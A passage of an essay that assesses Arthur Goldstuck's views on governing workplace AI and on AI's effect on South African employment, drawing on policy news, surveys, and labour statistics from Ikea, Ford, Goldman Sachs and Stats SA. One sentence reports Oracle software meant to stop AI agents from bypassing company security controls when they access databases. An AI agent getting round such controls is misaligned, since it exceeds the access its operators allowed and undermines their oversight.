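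The officials had made the same mistake as the lawyers in Pietermaritzburg, in a document about the responsible use of AI. Following Goldstuck's 2023 advice to double-check anything a bot produces would have caught it. The officials presumably knew the risk better than most office workers, so the episode also shows that a company policy is a limited safeguard.

The draft policy had created no legal duties, so its withdrawal mainly caused delay. Van Rooyen (2026) reports in *Radical rethink for South Africa's national AI policy* that the government changed its approach in July, deciding to issue guidelines and leave each sector to write its own AI strategy. In August, McLeod (2026) noted in *South Africa's AI policy collapse shows up in World Bank report* that the country was missing from the World Bank's list of economies with a national AI strategy. The redraft should reach cabinet by March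 2027 and open for public comment only after that, according to van Rooyen (2026) in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*. Companies that wait for state guidance on governing AI will probably wait through most of 2027.

### What Goldstuck wants companies to do

Goldstuck wants companies to supervise their use of AI rather than ban it. He wrote in 2025 that the genie is out of the bottle but should not "wander around the office unsupervised". His criticisms imply that companies need a company-wide strategy, a named person in charge, safeguards that go beyond a basic policy, and investment in staff skills. He also told The Media Online that he feared a split between those who use the technology "deliberately, strategically and ethically" and those who use it blindly or not at all.

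Security specialists from South Africa's institute for IT professionals give similar advice in ITWeb's *IITPSA SIGCyber experts call for governance-first approach* (2026). They recommend approved tools, clear policies and technical protection for sensitive information instead of trying to stamp out shadow AI. They believe most employees use unapproved tools to work faster, not to evade the rules. The Roadmap suggests that the technical protection matters most, since so many companies with an approved tool still had unofficial AI use.

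By late 2026 Goldstuck's emphasis had shifted from control to results. He told Malinga that "a language model on every desk does not automatically translate into business results", and 73% of the organisations in the Index had no tools to assess whether AI was delivering value. In November Goldstuck (2026), in *Oracle AI World*, described a Las Vegas conference where the European franchise owner of Burger King said that winning employees' trust in AI had been harder than developing it. He was now reporting on employees who would not use AI enough, whereas in 2025 he had worried about employees who used it too freely. One company can have both problems, because employees may trust a chatbot they chose themselves but resist a system chosen by head office.

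One of the restaurant company's AI agents looks for misconduct by flagging unusual transactions and gathering the relevant data. A person then checks what happened and decides what to do. In South Africa, that human check would help the company comply with section 71. Goldstuck also reported that Oracle had announced software to stop agents from bypassing a company's security controls when they access its databases directly, a danger his 2025 article on the Roadmap had not mentioned.

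## Whether AI will take South African jobs

Arguments about AI and employment often mix up three events: software takes over a task, an employer dismisses a worker, and an employer decides not to create a job. Suppose a call centre with 100 agents automates a task by giving password resets to a chatbot. If it then retrenches 20 agents, the job losses are easy to count. If it instead stops replacing agents who resign, it may also end up with 80, but without dismissing anyone. The applicants it would otherwise have hired lose out, and they never find out.

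Goldstuck's reassurances are mostly about dismissals. In South Africa, where millions of people are looking for work, the jobs that employers never create because of AI may matter more.

### AI as mathematics

Goldstuck's fullest argument appears in Joburg ETC's *South Africa’s big AI and jobs conundrum*, apparently from 2024:

1. AI is a tool like mathematics or physics, and it can improve working conditions by taking over tasks.
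2. If automation can do a job, it should. This makes a business more productive without dehumanising its workforce.
3. Even when automation displaces workers, greater efficiency often raises production, which creates other work.
4. AI lacks the human touch, so people keep the tasks that need empathy and judgement, such as parts of customer service.

Comparing AI to mathematics has the same weakness as comparing it to highways, because both comparisons treat AI as something that does nothing by itself. Until the middle of the last century, a "computer" was a person employed to do calculations by hand. AI seems more like the machines that replaced these people than like the mathematics that gave them work.

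The third step depends on how much output grows. If software cuts the labour needed for each unit of output by a share a, output must grow by a factor of 1/(1 − a) to keep the same number of people employed. A 20% saving in labour requires 25% more output, and a 50% saving requires twice as much. Output can grow that much. Acumen, a South African business magazine, gives the example of Henry Ford's Model T, which mass production made cheap enough for demand to soar. Demand could grow because many people already wanted a car and couldn't afford one. Customer service is different, because the number of complaints about late deliveries depends little on what it costs the company to answer them.

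### Ikea's chatbot and Ford's robots

Goldstuck's first example is Billie, Ikea's customer service chatbot, which he says led to retraining and no redundancies. Ingka Group, the largest operator of Ikea stores, confirms the retraining. By its account, Billie resolved about 47% of the enquiries it received from 2021 to 2023, or 3.2 million, and saved nearly €13 million. Ingka retrained 8,500 call-centre workers in skills such as remote interior design.

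Ingka was more cautious about redundancies. Asked in 2023 whether AI would reduce headcount, its head of personnel, Ulrika Biesert, replied, "That's not what we're seeing right now", according to RTÉ's *IKEA to hand 'run-of-the-mill' customer queries to AI bot Billie*. The number of people retrained also doesn't show how many more agents Ingka would have hired without Billie. If the 47% of enquiries handled by the chatbot had taken agents as long to answer as the rest, total enquiries would have had to rise by 89% to keep the same number of agents busy.

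Ingka instead needed the retrained staff to sell more. RTÉ reported €1.3 billion in revenue from remote interior design sales in the 2022 financial year, and Ingka wanted to triple these sales' share of its total revenue by 2028. In 2026 CX Today reported €1.25 billion for the latest year, up from €1.08 billion the year before. If the figures are comparable, the business has continued but has not grown since 2022.

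Ingka did announce 800 office job cuts in March 2026, mainly in Sweden and the Netherlands, according to Eurofound (2026), the European Union's agency for research on work. The company told Retail Dive that it wanted to "simplify the organisation". Neither account gives AI as the reason, and the jobs were not in call centres, so the cuts don't refute Goldstuck's example.

Unlike Ikea, some employers have chosen to cut jobs. Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said in September 2025 that AI agents had let him cut customer support from about 9,000 people to 5,000. Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced 45 call-centre redundancies that year after introducing a voice bot, then reversed them when it found that it still needed the staff. The bank's experience supports Goldstuck's point about the human touch.

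South African call centres face a further problem because many of them serve customers in Britain, the United States and Australia. If a British retailer buys a chatbot, call-centre workers in Cape Town may lose their jobs, and the new jobs for design advisers may be in Leeds.

The second example is Ford's assembly plant at Silverton in Pretoria, which installed 493 robots without reducing headcount, according to Joburg ETC. The headcount claim fits Ford's 2021 announcement of a R15.8 billion investment, which promised to raise the plant's capacity from 168,000 to 200,000 vehicles a year and create 1,200 jobs. The robots arrived as part of an expansion, and Ford sells most of the plant's pickups abroad. In August 2025 the company planned to cut more than 470 jobs, mostly at Silverton, apparently because of weaker demand. Employment at the plant seems to depend more on orders than on robots.

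One exporter can keep its workers by winning sales from factories elsewhere, but an economy cannot count on every employer doing so. Factory robots are also a poor guide to how generative AI will affect jobs. *Who are the Robots Coming For?* (Bhorat, Hill and colleagues, 2025) describes the traditional principle of automation, that a programmer must fully understand how a task is done before a machine can do it. Welding a car door fits that principle, but a language model learns from examples, so it can draft a tactful reply to an angry customer even though nobody has written down the rules for tact.

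### What Goldman Sachs predicted

In the free opening of *AI gives, even as it takes jobs away*, his column of 7 April 2024, Goldstuck (2024) wrote that the investment bank Goldman Sachs had predicted generative AI "would replace 300-million existing jobs". Goldman had written in March 2023 that generative AI could "expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation". Both "expose" and "equivalent" make this a weaker claim. The figure adds up parts of jobs, so if AI can do a quarter of the work of each of four bookkeepers, that counts as one full-time job, though all four may stay employed.

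Goldstuck turned Goldman's estimate about tasks into a forecast of lost jobs. This error made the bank's outlook sound gloomier than it was, which worked against his own hopeful argument. For the United States, the bank expected AI to replace about 7% of jobs and assist in 63%. Pask's *The nuanced impact of AI on the South African job market* is closer to the original, saying that AI will "affect" 300 million jobs.

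Goldman has since begun to measure losses. ar1123 reports in *The Missing Rung* that Goldman estimated in an April 2026 research note that AI had reduced American employment by a net figure of about 16,000 jobs a month over the previous year. That is about 192,000 jobs over the year, or a little over 0.1% of American payroll jobs.

The column also cited the World Economic Forum's 2020 forecast that 85 million jobs would disappear within five years and 97 million would appear. Goldstuck attributed the losses to AI, while the Forum had attributed them to a broader shift of work from people to machines. Its later forecasts vary widely:

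- In 2023 it expected employers to cut 83 million jobs and create 69 million, according to Currency's *The AI meteor is coming* (2024).
- In 2025 it expected 92 million losses and 170 million new jobs by 2030, a net gain of 78 million, according to UNU's *Balancing Job Security and Collective Rights in an Increasingly Automated World*.

The Forum's forecast for net jobs went from a gain of 12 million to a loss of 14 million and then to a gain of 78 million within five years. Most of the latest gain comes from trends unrelated to AI, such as population growth and the move to green energy. The Forum linked AI and information processing to only 11 million new jobs and 9 million lost ones. These forecasts are weak support for either optimism or alarm about AI.

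### What managers said

Goldstuck's Roadmap surveyed South African companies on whether generative AI threatens job roles. In 2025, 70% of respondents saw no threat, 16% a minor one, 14% a moderate one and 1% a significant one. The figures add up to 101% because of rounding. World Wide Worx concluded that fears of displacement "remain largely unfounded among respondents".

Two of the survey's answers conflict. When asked what they did with the time AI saved, 3% of respondents said they reduced headcount, but when asked about AI's effects, none reported a smaller staff. Perhaps those companies left posts empty and didn't attribute that to AI, or someone answered carelessly. The survey covered about 100 companies, so the 3% is only two or three of them and the conflict barely affects the totals, but it does show how much the answers depend on the wording of the questions.

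Some of the more common uses of saved time can also harm workers. Another 26% gave employees new tasks, which in some companies might otherwise have justified a new post. World Wide Worx links the 18% who reduced working hours to work-life balance, but shorter hours could also mean lower wages for workers paid by the hour.

The respondents were managers, most of them in IT, who may feel safer than the people whose work they automate. Joburg ETC elsewhere reports that nearly 70% of professionals fear displacement, with administrative staff, call-centre agents, data capturers and retail workers especially worried. Professionals' fears and managers' confidence are both poor predictors of job losses, and neither would reveal a hiring freeze, because the company has dismissed nobody and the applicants it would have hired are not in the survey.

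South African law probably makes this blind spot worse. According to the UNU article, an employer who retrenches workers for technological reasons must consult them, explore alternatives and pay severance. An employer who leaves a vacancy unfilled has none of these obligations. The law therefore protects people who have jobs and gives a cautious company some reason to adjust by not hiring.

### A country short of first jobs

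When Goldstuck made his case, official unemployment stood at 32.9%. SAnews' *Unemployment marginally increases in third quarter* (2026) puts it at 33.7% in the third quarter of 2026, with 8.6 million people unemployed and 16.8 million employed. Another 3.7 million had given up looking for work. The main objection to Goldstuck's argument is that it relies on displaced workers finding other work, and South Africa already has far more people looking for work than job openings.

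South Africa had high unemployment long before ChatGPT, and the small rise since Goldstuck spoke is almost no evidence of AI's effect on jobs. The official rate is too imprecise to show a modest effect. In a labour force of 25.4 million, the loss of 100,000 office jobs would raise it by about 0.4 percentage points if everyone affected kept looking for work. Anyone who stopped looking would not be counted in the official rate.

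Some evidence supports Goldstuck. Formal employment grew by 268,000 in the third quarter, and finance, which includes business services, added 111,000 jobs. A collapse in office work would probably have shown up there. Schutters (2026) also reports in *AI is in the workplace* that local business leaders see no immediate net job losses. A Daily Maverick (2026) columnist predicted in February that white-collar job losses would dominate the president's State of the Nation Address in 2027, but the third-quarter figures do not yet support that prediction.

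Young people are in a much weaker position. Their unemployment rate fell slightly to 47.3%, but Kathrada's *South Africa's unemployment rate rises to 33.7% in third quarter* (2026) notes that youth employment fell too. Only 10.1% of people aged 15 to 24 had a job in the first quarter, according to Stats SA's *South Africa’s Youth and the Labour Market in Q1 2026* (2026). Independent on Saturday's *Young South Africans are less likely to get jobs* (2026) cites an earlier official analysis that found nearly six in ten unemployed young people have never worked. Retraining like Ikea's can't reach them, because they have no employer to provide it.

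The best evidence on how AI affects entry-level workers comes from the United States. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records to find a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady, which is roughly the pattern a hiring freeze would produce. In *AI Does the Junior Work Now. So How Does Anyone Get In?*, drnickagentic compares this fall with a 5.6% rise in American graduate hiring in 2026, so young people may be moving into other work as well as losing opportunities.

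Companies' own explanations for layoffs are less reliable, since a firm with poor sales may prefer to blame AI. Even taken at face value, the early numbers were small. Fortune (2025) reported that American employers had attributed about 27,000 technology job cuts to AI since 2023, while announcing more than 806,000 cuts of all kinds in the first seven months of 2025. ITIF's *Will AI Really Eliminate Entry-Level Jobs?* (2026) argues that the United States could cope with far larger losses. Losing half of all entry-level white-collar jobs over five years would eliminate 2.6 million jobs a year, and American employers already lay off or fire about 20 million people annually. That is some reassurance in a country where most of those people soon find other work, but South Africa lacks the jobs for them to move into.

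PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) is more favourable to Goldstuck. It found headcount growth of 52% at the companies most exposed to AI, against 36% at the least exposed. AI may not be the reason, because technology and finance companies might have grown faster anyway. PwC also found that "seniorised" entry-level roles, which demand more of the judgement expected from experienced staff, had grown by 35% since 2019 while other entry-level roles had declined, a shift that disadvantages people who have never had a job.

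In call centres, AI can help beginners and still leave fewer jobs for them. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer support agents and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15% on average, with the largest gains among the less experienced. A school-leaver in Durban could become competent sooner with such a tool. But with a 15% gain, a call centre would need about 13% fewer agents to handle the same number of calls.

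It is also easy to exaggerate how much companies grow without hiring. Larry Fink, head of the asset manager BlackRock, told an audience in Sandton in 2024 that the firm had grown by about $4 trillion in five years and "we haven't really added any new employees", as Currency reported. BlackRock's staff grew more slowly than its assets, but its annual reports show an increase from about 16,200 employees at the end of 2019 to 19,800 at the end of 2023.

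Goldstuck's view of jobs has changed little since 2019, when he complained that forecasts of job losses ignored the jobs technology could create. In *Putting robots to work to create jobs for humans*, Goldstuck (2019) used robots at Ford's Fiesta plant in Cologne to argue that machines free engineers for more complex work. According to Engineering News, his revised 2025 book looks at AI "through the lens of human roles". This puts more emphasis on what people do with AI but doesn't change his argument about employment.

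Naidoo (2026) argues in *South Africa’s AI strategy must be pro-employment* that the country should steer AI towards helping workers instead of replacing them. This conflicts with Goldstuck's rule that any job that can be automated should be automated. Under that rule, a call centre should give all its simple enquiries to a chatbot. But a manager who wanted to train school-leavers might keep some of those enquiries for people, because beginners have to start with easy calls.
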